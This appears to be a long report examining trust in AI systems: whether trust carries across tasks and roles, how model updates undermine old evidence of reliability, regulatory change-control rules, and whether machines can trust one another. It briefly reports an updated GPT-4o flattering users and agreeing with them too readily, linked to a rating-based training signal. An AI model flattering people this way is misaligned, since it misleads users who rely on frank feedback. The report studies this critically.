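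Other roles bring other expectations. Kelsall imagines a beggar who trusts a devout Christian to keep her vow to help him. He trusts her as a Christian, so he expects her to act from religious duty and doesn't mind if she has no particular goodwill toward him. Kelsall writes the full form of trust as "x trusts y to Φ, as a Ψ", where Ψ is the role. Kelsall thinks there is always a role, even if it is only that of stranger.

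A critic could say that "I trust you as a friend" is just short for a list of actions and motives. Kelsall accepts that it may be possible to translate it this way, but argues that the role affects what the trustor expects on each occasion, and so what counts as letting him down. The role doesn't guarantee that the trustor should trust the person with everything a friend might do. If John knew that Charlie was a compulsive gossip, their friendship would not be a good enough reason to tell him a secret.

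A role can guide people when a new task comes up, because it carries expectations about cases that nobody listed. If the hospital treats the agent as a bed manager, its staff know roughly what the agent should do in a flood, such as asking the doctors which patients can travel before it arranges anything with another hospital. But the role only establishes what the agent ought to do. A human bed manager's training is some reason to think that he will do it, but giving a program the same title is no reason to think that the program will.

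### Acting through trust

In *Disappointed Yet Unbetrayed*, Hinchman proposes a different three-place form, in which A does something "through trust in B". A might believe what B says, follow B's advice or make plans because of B's promise. Here the action is A's own, although A may do no more than take it for granted that B will act.

Hinchman arrives at this view by separating disappointed trust from betrayed trust. If someone forces B to do what A trusted her to do, A's trust may be betrayed even though B did it. If B breaks a promise because, in unexpected circumstances, keeping it would harm the interests A wanted it to serve, A's trust is disappointed but not betrayed. Hinchman thinks that if trust were basically about B doing a particular thing, it would be hard to explain why B can stay faithful to A without doing it.

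Suppose the agent tells the manager that its list will be ready by two o'clock, and she orders ambulances for that time. In Hinchman's terms, she orders them through trust in the agent, which he contrasts with reliance on a track record. Someone who accepts a speaker's assurance may have no positive evidence that the speaker is reliable, but she would stop relying on him if she learned that he wasn't.

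That is the kind of trust the manager would need, since the agent has no record at this task. But it is safe only if she would see signs of trouble in time. She will know at two o'clock if the list is late, but if the agent has chosen a patient who is too ill to move, she might not find out until he is in the ambulance. Hinchman also thinks that someone who gives an assurance takes on an obligation to be worthy of the other's trust, but Ryan would deny that the agent can have any obligations.

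### A fourth place for the situation

Some accounts add the situation as another term. In *The Many Facets of Trust*, Baratella, Amaral and colleagues propose that trust relates four things: x trusts y for goal g in situation s. In their example, Tom trusts Roger Federer to play tennis well on the grass courts at Wimbledon but not on the clay courts at Roland Garros. The goal is the same, but Federer's style of play suits only the grass.

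A separate fourth place for the circumstances is a reminder to ask about them, since people often leave them out when they describe a task, although they could be included in the task itself, as in "to play well on grass". Kearns's idea that trust holds in a context serves much the same purpose. Even if the hospital had tested the agent on transfers, it would probably have done so on an ordinary day with a doctor free to check the list. Those results might not hold at night, with a ward flooding and half the records out of date.

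Baratella and colleagues also distinguish kinds of trust by what the trustee has committed to. In "ground trust", their weakest kind, the trustor counts on something because she believes that it can do what she needs and that its weaknesses won't prevent it. Tom can have ground trust in his laptop to hold down his papers on a windy day. "Strong trust" also requires an explicit commitment that the trustor knows about. Baratella and colleagues treat a machine's commitments as those of its producer. Anna has strong trust in her self-driving car to take her to work safely, because her contract with its producer covers this. People who use software for something it wasn't designed to do have only ground trust in it.

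If the agent's maker sold it for booking theatres, the manager who asks it to choose patients is using it much as Tom uses his laptop. If the maker sold it as a general-purpose assistant, it is harder to say what the maker committed to, because customers can infer from that label that they may ask the agent for almost anything, but not which tasks the maker expects it to do well.

### From tested tasks to an untested one

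The manager could reason from the agent's record to trust in the agent in several ways, none of them valid.

- **She trusts it to do one thing, so she trusts it.** Baratella and colleagues mention a murderer who trusts another murderer to keep his secrets because the other doesn't want to bother a fellow killer. He needn't trust him in any other way.
- **She trusts it to do one thing, so she trusts it to do another.** Faulkner trusts his mechanic to quote a fair price but not to deliver his mail. He doesn't distrust the mechanic, since delivering mail isn't the mechanic's job.
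- **She trusts it to do something in one situation, so she trusts it to do the same thing in another.** Tom, who has no green card, trusts Mary to help him find a job in the United States because she belongs to the mob. If she didn't, he wouldn't trust her to help.
- **She trusts it in one role, so she trusts it in another.** The beggar trusts the Christian to keep her vow, but he doesn't trust her as a friend.
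- **She trusts it to do many things, so she trusts it in general.** A thousand bookings may all depend on the agent's ability to match requests with free slots. They say little about whether it can judge who is fit to travel.

The last of these is the most tempting, and Noonan's view shows how to strengthen it. If the context fixes which tasks count, trusting the system with a long enough list of them could amount to trusting the system. But the manager would still need a reason to think that the untested task resembles the ones on the list. A varied list helps more than a long one. If the agent had also handled discharges, staff shortages and a power cut, and had checked the records and consulted doctors each time, the manager would have reason to expect it to do the same in a flood.

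Trusting a system also does not always imply trusting it to do a particular task. According to Fischer, general trust implies trust across a significant range of tasks, but not necessarily every task. A manager can sincerely say that she trusts the agent without trusting it to choose patients for transfer.

She can also change the task so that her existing trust covers it. The doctor on the ward could mark which patients are fit to travel and how urgently they need treatment, and the agent could then match twelve of them to the available beds and ambulances. The agent has done similar work all year, and the doctor would make the judgement that nobody has tested the agent on.

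## What happens to trust when the system changes

By the end of May, the radiologist has seen 1,000 of the scan reader's results on collapsed lungs, and 980 were right. On 1 June the maker installs a new version, which she has never used. The old version's record gives her a reason to trust the new one only if the two are similar in the ways that matter for finding collapsed lungs.

Most people would say that an updated system is still the same system. They could mean that it has the same name, maker or function, the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training and uses to compute its outputs), or the same dispositions (its tendencies to respond in certain ways to certain kinds of scan). An update can preserve some of these and change others, and they are not equally good reasons to keep using old evidence.

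### What makes it the same system

A shared name is a poor reason to trust a new version of a system as much as the old one. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and kept the name. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily, and the company began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI said in May that its pre-release tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. If someone had been using GPT-4o for almost a year to get frank criticism of her essays, that experience would have misled her that week.

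A shared maker is a better reason to trust the new version if the maker built and tested both versions in the same way. But this is mainly a reason to trust the maker's methods, and even good methods sometimes produce a bad version.

Old evidence about a model may no longer apply even if its weights haven't changed. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had got worse. The company traced the worse answers to three faults in the systems that ran the models. The models themselves and their names hadn't changed. One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs, affecting 16% of that model's requests in the worst hour, on 31 August.

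Requiring identical weights is also too strict. Retraining can change every weight slightly but leave almost every answer the same, in which case the old results are still good evidence. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* makes a similar objection to the view that an artefact stays the same only if it keeps all its parts, since that would mean nothing that changes physically could persist.

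Function alone is too loose a test, because a scan reader that misses every third collapsed lung still has the function of finding them. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, therefore adds two conditions, adapting work on artefacts by Massimiliano Carrara and Pieter Vermaas. A system's "trustworthiness profile" lists the requirements it must meet in its setting, such as accuracy, fairness and explainability, and its "trustworthiness level" is a score for how well it meets them at a given time. On this account, an AI system persists from one time to another if its function, profile and level are the same at both.

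Ferrario describes a system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. An outbreak of respiratory disease brings in older patients than the system was built for, so its provider retrains it overnight for about a month. The provider also adds constraints to reduce disparities between age groups, and a module that explains a decision by describing what would have changed it. Meanwhile, the hospital's engineers make other changes. The system's accuracy remains stable, but clinicians find its explanations have become empty and don't help them talk to patients' families. The provider insists nothing essential has changed. Many clinicians disagree, and some no longer trust the system.

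Ferrario's criterion supports the clinicians, because the new constraints and explanations alter the profile. It would count as the same system only if the provider had specified such changes in advance and the system's score was robust to them. The example also shows why accuracy alone is a poor test of whether a system is still the same. The clinicians had relied on the system for explanations as well as priorities, and their good experience of the old explanations gave them no evidence about the new ones.

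The difficulty is choosing the score. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* gives a toy example in which a system scores 1 if its accuracy is at least 90%, 0.5 if it is between 70% and 90%, and 0 otherwise. On this scale, a scan reader whose accuracy falls from 98% to 91% is still the same system. But the radiologist should reread scans whenever the error rate is above about 3.3%, given that an undetected error is 30 times as bad as having to reread a scan. She should therefore check the 91% version's readings but not the 98% version's.

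A finer scale would solve this, and Ferrario allows designers to choose one. The right scale would then depend on the decision. An update that raised the error rate from 0.5% to 2% would make no difference on most wards, but it would on the newborn ward, where the threshold is 1%. So the two versions could count as the same system on most wards and as different systems on the newborn ward. This is harmless here, though it may be odd to say of a ship or a statue, because the radiologist only wants to know whether she can use her old evidence.

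A larger problem is that someone has to measure the June version's level before applying the criterion, and the radiologist had hoped her record would make this unnecessary. So on 1 June she can't yet use the criterion to find out whether her old evidence is still relevant, though she can in July.

She needs the new version to have the same dispositions toward the scans her hospital sends it. Average accuracy can stay the same while these dispositions change. Both versions might be right 98% of the time, but if the May version's errors were scattered and the June version's were all on children's scans, her record of the May version's results would be a bad guide to how the June version performs on the children's ward. She can't observe dispositions directly, so she has to decide how much weight to give old results while she collects new ones.

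### How much the old record should count

Suppose the radiologist started by treating every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely for the scan reader. This is a uniform prior, which is a Beta distribution with both parameters set to 1. After f failures in n scans, her estimate of the error rate is (f + 1)/(n + 2). With 20 failures in 1,000 scans, it is 21/1,002, or 2.1%. That is below 3.3%, so she has stopped rereading.

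Suppose the June update raises the true error rate to 20%, and the system gets 4 of the next 20 scans wrong. Suppose also, for the moment, that she finds out about all 4 errors. If she adds them to her old record, her estimate of the error rate is only 25/1,022, or 2.4%, so she will continue not to check the system's work.

She could instead discount old evidence by multiplying the weight of every earlier result by some factor each time a new one arrives. With a factor of 0.95, the weights of her past results add up to no more than 20, so even a very long record counts as only 20 scans. If the failures before the update were evenly spread, she has the equivalent of 0.4 failures in 20 scans, and her estimate of the failure rate is 1.4/22, or 6.4%. Even a perfect record would leave it at 1/22, or 4.5%. She would never stop checking, so on the view that trust means less checking, she would never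 come to trust the system.

With a factor of 0.99, her record counts as 100 scans. Her estimate is 2.9% before the update, so she stops checking, and 6.2% after the 20 new scans, so she starts again. But this factor also causes false alarms, because a short run of bad luck would often push her estimate above 3.3% even if nothing had changed.

If the maker announces the update, she can set her old results aside and start a new record. If she then sees four failures in 20 scans, her estimate of the failure rate is 5/22, or 22.7%, which is close to the true rate.

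| Treatment of old results | Estimate before the update | Estimate after 20 more scans |
|---|---|---|
| Count them in full | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| Discount by 0.95 per scan | 6.4% | 16.9% |
| Discount by 0.99 per scan | 2.9% | 6.2% |
| Restart at the update | 2.1% | 22.7% |

These figures are based on the assumptions that results are independent, failures are evenly spread within each version, and the prior doesn't fade.

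Restarting wastes effort when the update turns out to be harmless. If the error rate is still 2%, the radiologist will reread about 70 scans before her new estimate falls below the threshold. The rereading uses 70 units and prevents errors equivalent to about 42, a net loss of 28.

Counting the old record in full leads to a much larger loss when the update is bad. Her estimate reaches the threshold only when the new version's errors have caused 372 units more loss than rereading its scans would have. This takes about 75 scans at an error rate of 20% and about 745 at 5%, so a slightly worse version escapes notice for longer but does the same total damage. Given the two losses, she should restart her record if there is more than about a 7% chance that an update has pushed the error rate above the threshold.

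All this assumes that she sees the failures. A radiologist who has stopped rereading will learn about a missed lung only if the patient gets worse or another doctor notices. If she counts every unchallenged result as a success, 20 scans from the worse version will lower her estimate from 2.10% to 2.05%, and she will trust the system slightly more even though it has become worse.

Rereading a sample of scans helps, but slowly. If the hospital rereads one scan in ten, it will reread 2 of the first 20, and there is a 64% chance that neither will contain an error. The hospital should do most of its rereading just after an update, when its old evidence is weakest, and reread less once the new version has its own record.

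### Systems that get better with use

Old evidence can also make people trust a system too little. An assistant that learns on the job makes many of its mistakes early. If it fails at 50 of its first 100 tasks and 2 of the next 100, someone who counts all 200 equally will estimate its error rate at 26%, when it is now about 2%. Many users would have given up on it before the 200th task.

In *PAL Boot Camp*, Lange, Carlin and colleagues (2007) studied this problem for the United States Navy. The software came from the Personalized Assistant that Learns programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and it learned new tasks after deployment. The Navy normally installed a system only after it had been shown to meet its requirements, which was impossible for an assistant that had yet to learn its job. They proposed training assistants in simulated operations first, as the military does with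 recruits.

They sketched three ways a person's performance might change when working with such an assistant. On the "expected" curve, performance drops at first because teaching takes time, then rises above its old level and flattens out. On the "abandonment" curve, performance improves too slowly, so the user gives up and goes back to working alone. On the "disaster" curve, performance keeps falling, but the user keeps trying.

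To find out what makes the difference, they simulated operations of 100 tasks, each with a deadline and a reward. A task could have several methods, each made up of smaller tasks, and the assistant had to know both the steps and the relevant concepts. Teaching the assistant a task took the user longer than doing the task alone.

Lange and colleagues compared ten models of user behaviour. Three simulated users worked alone. One used the fastest method, one stuck to a favourite method, and one used a favourite but dropped it if it proved too slow. Two more users matched the two with favourite methods, except that they let the assistant help. A "greedy" user took whatever help was already available and never taught the assistant, while a more enlightened one taught it a concept if that made the current task quicker. The remaining three, called "realistic", taught the assistant as long as they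 could still meet their deadlines. One taught only concepts, one also taught new tasks, and one taught both and spent any spare time on further teaching.

The user's behaviour mattered most. Lange and colleagues measured each factor's effect by partial eta squared, the share of the variation a factor explains once the effects of the others have been set aside. It was 0.76 for the user's behaviour, 0.43 for the assistant's prior knowledge and only 0.01 for the complexity of the work. The user who taught in spare time did best. Users who stuck to a favourite method did badly almost regardless of the assistant's prior knowledge.

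With the weaker strategies, an assistant needed to know roughly 20% to 30% of the relevant material in advance to avoid being abandoned. Broad, patchy knowledge was usually better than complete knowledge of a few tasks, unless those tasks came up early. Observability, the share of the work that the assistant could learn by watching, had an effect of 0.53, but it helped significantly only above 30%, and the only higher level tested was 100%.

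The successful user had to spend time on an assistant whose record didn't yet justify it. Lange and colleagues concluded that the Navy should prepare users as well as software, perhaps by sending them to the boot camp together. The simulation is weaker evidence about trust itself, because its users followed fixed rules and could not become discouraged. Its assistants also only gained knowledge, whereas retraining can make a system worse at something it used to do well.

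### Knowing what a system will do and knowing why

If the radiologist knew why the scan reader behaved as it did, she might not have to start again after every update. Discussing autonomous weapons in *Trust but Verify*, Roff and Danks (2018) make a similar distinction between two kinds of trust. One kind depends only on judging that something is predictable or reliable, and people can have it in any artefact. The other is deeper and interpersonal, and depends on understanding the trustee's values, beliefs and dispositions.

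In slides for a talk, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, Roff and Danks distinguish thin trust, which depends on knowing what something will do, from thick trust, which depends on knowing why it acts. Soldiers need only thin trust in a rifle, because they only need to know what it will do in familiar conditions. They need thick trust in one another, because battles produce situations that no training covers. Thin trust in an autonomous weapon is hard to achieve because it can do unexpected things even in familiar conditions, and thick trust is hard because it doesn't have human reasons for soldiers to understand. Roff and Danks therefore expected more autonomy to bring less trust, at least in the near future.

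Danks (2017), in *Finding trust and understanding in autonomous technologies*, gives the example of a ball rolling into the road. A human driver slows down because a child may be running after it. A self-driving car might detect only an obstacle and swerve around it at full speed. Passengers who had watched the car drive well for months would have been wrong to assume that it drove for the same reasons they would. Danks thinks people can't develop interpersonal trust in such a car just by watching it drive, because they will misunderstand why it acts as it does.

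Danks trusts his computer because he knows how it will function, and says he would stop trusting it if it began to behave differently. An update can therefore end this thin trust even if it improves the system. Thick trust, however, can survive surprising behaviour. Danks still trusts his wife when she surprises him, because he understands her beliefs and values.

But an update can also change whatever serves as a machine's values. OpenAI attributed GPT-4o's flattery partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Suppose a user had believed that the older model criticized her essays to help her improve. When the new model praised them, she could have kept that belief by assuming her writing had got better, and so explained away the evidence that the model had changed. An update can change every copy of a model overnight, while people's values rarely change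 that fast.

Wood doubts that people need to understand a machine's reasoning to trust it, since they can't see into other people's minds either. He thinks an opaque weapon could earn trust if it worked in every test and held back whenever a target was unclear. Explanations might even reduce trust, because a system that gives a wrong explanation may seem worse than one that gives none. Danks would reply that people understand one another well enough because they think in broadly similar ways. Even if Wood is right, only the tested version of the weapon has earned trust. If its maker retrains it, someone has to check whether it still holds back.

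Roff and Danks suggest three ways to build thick trust in an autonomous weapon, and think that armies may need all of them. A specialist could handle it, as soldiers handle dogs. The whole unit could train with it, in a boot camp or on low-stakes missions. Or armies could change how they develop and buy weapons, so that everyone involved understands them. With the first two, soldiers learn about one version of the weapon and would have to train again after a major update. Trust built the third way would survive updates better, because people who understand how a weapon's makers develop it may be able to work out what a new version has in common with the old one.

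### Trusting the process that produces each version

Computational reliabilism, a theory developed by the philosopher Juan Manuel Durán and others, also bases trust on how people make and use a system. According to *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025), the theory holds that people can be justified in believing an algorithm's output without seeing how the algorithm works, if the output comes from a reliable process, one that gives results of scientific value more often than not.

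Durán and Pozzi identify three kinds of evidence that a process is reliable, which they call "reliability indicators". The first is technical performance, which includes the system's accuracy and the methods used to test it and curate its data. The second is how well the system embodies established science. The third is whether its results survive debate among people qualified to judge them. After an AI system from the company BenevolentAI identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19, other researchers warned of herpes infections in some patients, and the team advised caution in prescribing the drug to those patients. Durán and Pozzi think that disputes like this strengthen the justification for relying on AI.

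The theory can accommodate change, at least in principle. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, says a reliable algorithm is one that people have "specified, coded, used, and maintained" with the help of reliability indicators. Since this process includes maintenance, retraining need not interrupt it. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) adds that reliability gives people only defeasible reasons to act on an output, meaning reasons that new information can cancel. News of an update could cancel them.

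Some indicators go out of date faster than others. The maker can test a new version of the scan reader in a day, but doctors may need a year to run a trial and argue about the results. Baricitinib stayed the same drug throughout the debate about it, but if the scan reader changes every month, doctors will be debating a version that their hospitals stopped using long ago.

Durán and Pozzi warn of a "tyranny of the few", in which a handful of available indicators influence people's judgement too much. This is especially likely just after an update, when the only new evidence may be the maker's own accuracy test. They also worry about rare, serious errors. A generally reliable system that tells a cancer patient he is healthy still counts as reliable under the theory, and they ask whether doctors are entitled to go on relying on it. When the system has just changed, doctors also have to find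 out whether the error was one of the rare failures they had accepted or a sign that the new version fails more often.

Another long-standing objection to reliabilism is the generality problem. Every output comes from many processes at once, some broad and some narrow, and these can differ in reliability. A result from the June scan reader comes from both the June version and the maker's practice of retraining and testing a model each month. The radiologist has almost no evidence about the relevant process if it is the June version. She may have a lot if it is the maker's practice, but that evidence consists of past updates instead of past scans.

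Suppose the maker has released 13 updates and none has pushed the error rate above the threshold. Starting again from a uniform prior, she would estimate a 1/15, or 6.7%, chance that the next one will. That is just under the 7% at which restarting her record becomes worthwhile, so after a little more than a year of harmless updates she could begin to carry her old results over. If the maker had released only 6, the chance would be 12.5%, and she should still restart each time.

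This makes trust in the maker measurable, but the original problem remains because the maker's practice can change too. For example, the company might dismiss its testing team or start training on a different hospital's images. Thirteen good updates would then be evidence about a process the company no longer uses. The radiologist is less likely to hear about such a change than about a new version of the software.

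### Rules for systems that change after approval

Regulators face the same choice between relying on old evidence and asking for more. Lyons, Clark and colleagues (2017), in *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems*, described aviation safety rules that implied critical software must always give the same output for the same input. They proposed testing autonomous systems throughout their working lives, using varied scenarios and built-in checks that compare a system's behaviour with fixed limits while it runs.

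MITRE's *A Framework for Discussing Trust in Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2017) suggested matching a system's authority to the trust it has earned. Aviation regulators do this when they let airlines fly twin-engined aircraft further from the nearest suitable airport as confidence in the engines grows. The hospital could do the reverse and reduce the scheduling agent's authority after an update. For the first 70 scans or so, the agent would need a person to approve each urgent flag before moving the patient.

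In the United States, the maker of a medical device can agree on some changes with the regulator in advance, under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022. The maker can submit a "predetermined change control plan" to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) along with the device. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application for each one.

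The FDA's December 2024 guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that a plan describe the changes the maker intends to make, set out how it will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The maker of the scan reader might plan to retrain it monthly on new images and promise not to release any version that finds fewer collapsed lungs than the last in either adults or children. The FDA would be accepting the maker's process for producing new versions before those versions existed, much as computational reliabilism would recommend.

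American law is stricter when makers use one device as evidence for another. A maker can often get a new device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. But if the older device has changed under a plan, the comparison must be with the version the FDA originally cleared or approved. A device can go through a dozen planned updates without a new application, but none of the updated versions can support a competitor's claim of equivalence.

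The European Union's AI Act also distinguishes planned changes from unplanned ones. A provider must show that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market, and must then monitor whether it still does. According to Ferrario, a later change is a "substantial modification" if it affects compliance and the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment, or if it alters the purpose the system was assessed for. The modified system then counts as a new one and needs a new assessment. The scan reader would legally remain the same system after monthly retraining if its maker had planned and documented the retraining in advance.

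Ferrario argues that the Act in effect applies his criterion for when a system persists, because the Act's test is whether the purpose and the requirements are still the same. But the Act does not specify how to combine accuracy, robustness and other properties into one level of trustworthiness. A provider and a hospital could therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a change was substantial.

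Ferrario also finds that the Act has no test for whether two stand-alone systems are the same at a given time. He imagines a vendor offering facial recognition systems to two airports. The systems are equally accurate, but one is faster and costs more. Officials say they are the same product, since passengers are queuing anyway, but the vendor disagrees. On Ferrario's criterion, the answer depends on whether speed was among the requirements. The same question arises when a fault appears in one hospital's copy of a system and other hospitals want to know whether to withdraw theirs. The EU's rules on medical devices let makers use clinical data from one device to support another if the two are similar enough technically, biologically and clinically, but Ferrario thinks the wording is too loose to settle when two AI systems are the same.

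Both sets of rules let a regulator accept a change before anyone knows how it will perform in a particular hospital. Even if the June version passes every test in its maker's plan, it may do worse on images from an old scanner that the tests didn't include. The radiologist should still reread the first scans it handles, and the plan can help her decide which ones. If the plan shows that the maker tested each version on adults but not on newborns, she should start with scans from the newborn ward.

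## Whether a machine can itself trust another machine

When the scan reader flags a collapsed lung, the scheduling agent moves the patient up the queue without rechecking the scan. For convenience, this report has so far said that the agent trusts the scan reader. Whether it really does depends on whether any machine can trust, and on whether present-day machines trust each other or only perform a calculation that engineers call trust.

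People can answer these questions separately. A philosopher might accept that a machine with feelings could trust, but deny that a program trusts when it compares a success rate with a threshold. An engineer might think that trusting is just making an estimate and acting on it, as Taddeo's e-trust comes close to implying. On that view, the program's calculation is trust.

Durante (2010), in *What Is the Model of Trust for Multi-agent Systems?*, sets out two positions. According to the first, people and programs can rely on artificial agents but not trust them, because designers want such agents to be predictable and because trust requires a human relationship. According to the second, no network of interacting agents is fully predictable, so an agent has to act on incomplete information much as a person does, and it can trust without any human contact.

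### Accounts that let a machine trust

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf wanted a definition that would help software developers, so they wrote one that covers people and artificial agents alike. It draws on Taddeo's work and has six parts:

- Trust is a relation between a trustor and a trustee, and either may be human or artificial.
- The trustor decides to delegate something that matters to one of its goals.
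- The trustor takes a risk. The less it knows about the trustee, the greater the risk and the more trust it needs.
- The trustor expects to gain.
- The trustee may not know that the trustor trusts it.
- Good results encourage the trustor to go on trusting.

A simple machine can meet the definition. A "decision" can be an IF/THEN statement in a program, and the gain that an agent expects can be its designer's. The scheduling agent qualifies if it estimates the chance that a flag is genuine, acts when that chance is high enough, and raises its estimate after each good flag. If its designer programmed it to accept every flag, it doesn't qualify, even though it moves the same patients, because it makes no estimate that good results could raise.

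The argument is weakest on expected gain. If it is the hospital that gains from a genuine flag and loses from a false one, we could just as well say that the hospital trusts the scan reader and that the agent carries out the hospital's policy.

Wolf, Grodzinsky and Miller (2024), in *Generative AI and Its Implications for Definitions of Trust*, revised the definition for chatbots built on generative models. Such a program may behave as though it trusts a partner even if it contains no number that a developer could read as its level of trust. It may also be unable to tell whether its partner is a person or a program, so they added a class for partners of unknown type. In one of their cases, an employee sent $25 million after a video call on which everyone else was a deepfake. The scheduling agent has the same difficulty when it receives a request to hold a bed, since the sender could be a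 doctor or a program that writes like one.

On Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone's account, as Durante summarises it, trust consists of an attitude, a decision to rely on the other agent, and the act of entrusting it with a task. The attitude has to be more than a prediction from past frequencies. The trustor must base its prediction on beliefs that the trustee is competent, willing and persistent, understands the goal, and has some motive to pursue it. The trustor must also believe that it needs the trustee, or would do better with its help, and that circumstances will not get in the way.

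A scheduling agent that stores only "970 genuine flags out of 1,000" doesn't meet these conditions. Suppose it also records that the scan reader does well on adults, does poorly on images from one old scanner, and sends flags late when the network is busy. It can then explain its prediction by features of the scan reader and its surroundings. If 25 of the 30 bad flags came from the old scanner, the agent can also distrust flags from that scanner and still accept the rest.

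Willingness is harder to find in the scan reader, because it doesn't intend anything. The idea makes more sense for a partner that handles several jobs. The agent could expect a transport-booking program to finish a task, or to drop it when a more profitable request arrives. The agent's records count as beliefs if a belief is any internal state that represents how things are and guides action, but not if believing requires consciousness.

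Durante also points out that the attitude comes in degrees but the decision is binary. Even if the agent is 97% confident in a flag, it must either move the patient or leave him where he is.

On this account, many of the controls on machines don't involve trust. In Durante's example, a music producer can sign a contract that compensates her if a band fails to play, or use playback so that the concert goes ahead even if the band can't perform. She needs to trust the musicians only if she wants them to play live. Computer networks rely heavily on safeguards like playback. Kearns describes "Zero Trust" security, in which a network gives each device minimal permissions until it passes strong authentication checks, under the slogan "never trust, always verify". Such a check can establish that a flag came from the scan reader but not that the patient has a collapsed lung, which leaves room for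 the scheduling agent to trust the scan reader's finding.

Jeff Buechner and Herman Tavani base their account of trust on what a trustor thinks ought to happen. Buechner (2020), in *A Revision of the Buechner–Tavani Model of Digital Trust*, restates the model's five conditions for A to trust B. First, A has a normative expectation that B will do something, meaning that A holds B to it and doesn't merely predict it. Second, B is responsible for doing it. Third, A is disposed to expect that B will do it responsibly. Fourth, A could be mistaken. Fifth, once the first four conditions hold, A develops a disposition to trust B.

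To extend this to machines, Buechner and Tavani adapt an idea from the philosopher Margaret Urban Walker. Passengers on a subway platform expect strangers to leave them enough room to stand safely, and they know that the strangers expect the same of them. Walker calls such a setting a zone of default trust. The trust becomes diffuse when people trust the institution that runs the setting rather than any particular person. Buechner and Tavani argue that programs can be part of such a zone, for example when they handle online payments, and can then trust people and one another. In *Levels of trust in the context of machine ethics*, Tavani uses the same model to argue that people and artificial agents can have trust relationships at several levels.

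A hospital is plausibly a zone of default trust. Staff who see the word "urgent" expect that whoever or whatever wrote it had a reason. This explains how a nurse can hold the scan reader's flags to a standard, but it is less clear how the scheduling agent can. Buechner (2025), in *Some Circumstances Under Which It Is Rational for Human Agents Not to Trust...*, answers that people make programs their surrogates, as a ticket machine stands in for an airline's staff. The program then has normative expectations by stipulation. But if the expectation exists only because the hospital stipulated it, it is hard to see why it belongs to the agent rather than the hospital.

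A better test would be whether the agent distinguishes what the scan reader ought to do from what it usually does. Suppose the scan reader has often pointed out broken ribs, although that isn't its job, and one day it misses one. An agent that only predicts would lower the scan reader's rating. An agent with something like a normative expectation would not, but it would lower the rating if the scan reader missed a problem in the lungs, which it is supposed to find, and would ask the scan reader's maker for an explanation. A programmer could write such an agent today. It would have the outward form of a normative expectation, and critics would have to say what else it needs.

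### Staying the same trustor

Buechner argues that a machine needs a self to trust another machine. His 2020 revision adds conditions that require a trustor to trust itself before it can trust anyone else, for two reasons. First, people change over time, and someone who can't count on her later self to do what she now expects of it could hardly count on another person. Second, a trustor needs to rely on her own judgement. Buechner imagines a student who applies a rule of logic correctly without knowing why it is valid. Her teacher can accept her conclusions, but she has no reason to accept them herself. If another teacher offers to explain the rule, she has to judge whether to believe him, so she must already be worthy of her own trust in some matters.

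Self-trust raises a problem about identity. Derek Parfit argued that a person's continued existence consists only in links of memory and character between earlier and later times, and that there is no separate self that has the memories. Because these links come in degrees, someone who expects to change a great deal could reasonably regard her later self as another person. Buechner thinks she would then have no good reason to trust that later self. He doubts that it makes sense to trust oneself for only five minutes, and suggests that the period may have to exceed a year.

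Suppose an agent in a network breaks down and engineers restore it. On Parfit's view, "the same agent came back" and "a replacement arrived" can be two descriptions of the same facts. The network would then need a convention for which agent is which. Buechner thinks nobody can justifiably hold an agent to an expectation if its identity is a matter of convention. He concludes that Parfit's view is incompatible with every kind of trust, including trust between machines.

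Suppose that on Monday the scheduling agent agrees to accept the scan reader's flags for a week and review the results on Friday. On Wednesday its maker replaces the underlying model but keeps the notes. On Friday the new model reads the notes and carries out the review. If the maker had instead kept the model and wiped the notes, the agent would have had the same dispositions but no record of the agreement. The notes therefore matter more than the weights for keeping the agreement. But if trust required a year of stable selfhood, an agent that got a new model every few months would fail in both cases.

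Buechner underestimates conventions. A bank remains the same bank after a merger because the law determines which debts it still owes, and customers can justifiably hold it to those debts. Computer networks likewise give each agent an address and a secret key, and engineers can decide that whatever holds the key after a repair inherits the earlier agent's commitments. The convention is justified if it lets other agents send messages to the right place and identify which agent made which commitments.

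Buechner has a more difficult case, in which an agent owes a penalty that it can avoid by doing another task. The agent correctly works out which agent owes the penalty but doesn't realise that it is that agent, so it never does the task. The penalty stops the whole group from finishing important work. An engineer could add a rule that any penalty addressed to a certain key triggers the other task. In his 2025 paper, Buechner denies that such a rule gives a machine self-knowledge. He argues that if D is a full description of the agent, programmers can give it the equation "me = D", but it still won't know that it is D, because it can't understand "me".

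In 2020 he left open whether a computer could have a self, and conjectured that having the concept of one might be enough. He now holds that no machine can have a self, or even a simulation of one. On his original model, a machine can trust only as a surrogate. On the revised one, it is never rational for people to trust machines, because no machine can stand in for someone's trust in himself. He also says that a self survives radical changes such as amnesia. If he is right, the scheduling agent is unable to trust because it never had a self, not because its memory or weights change.

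The argument depends on the requirement that a trustor trust itself. But someone too ill to drive may distrust herself and trust a friend to drive. Buechner replies that she still trusts her judgement that she shouldn't drive. That is true, but it suggests that a trustor mainly needs to judge its own competence well. A machine can do this to some extent, for example by recording how often partners it rated highly later failed.

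Updates still matter under this weaker requirement. Suppose the old scheduling agent counted a flag as genuine if the patient received treatment within an hour, while the new one counts it only once a doctor confirms the diagnosis. A stored rating of 97% for the scan reader would then be based on the old criterion, so the new agent should recalculate it before acting on it, even if the scan reader hasn't changed.

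### Whether anything is at stake for the machine

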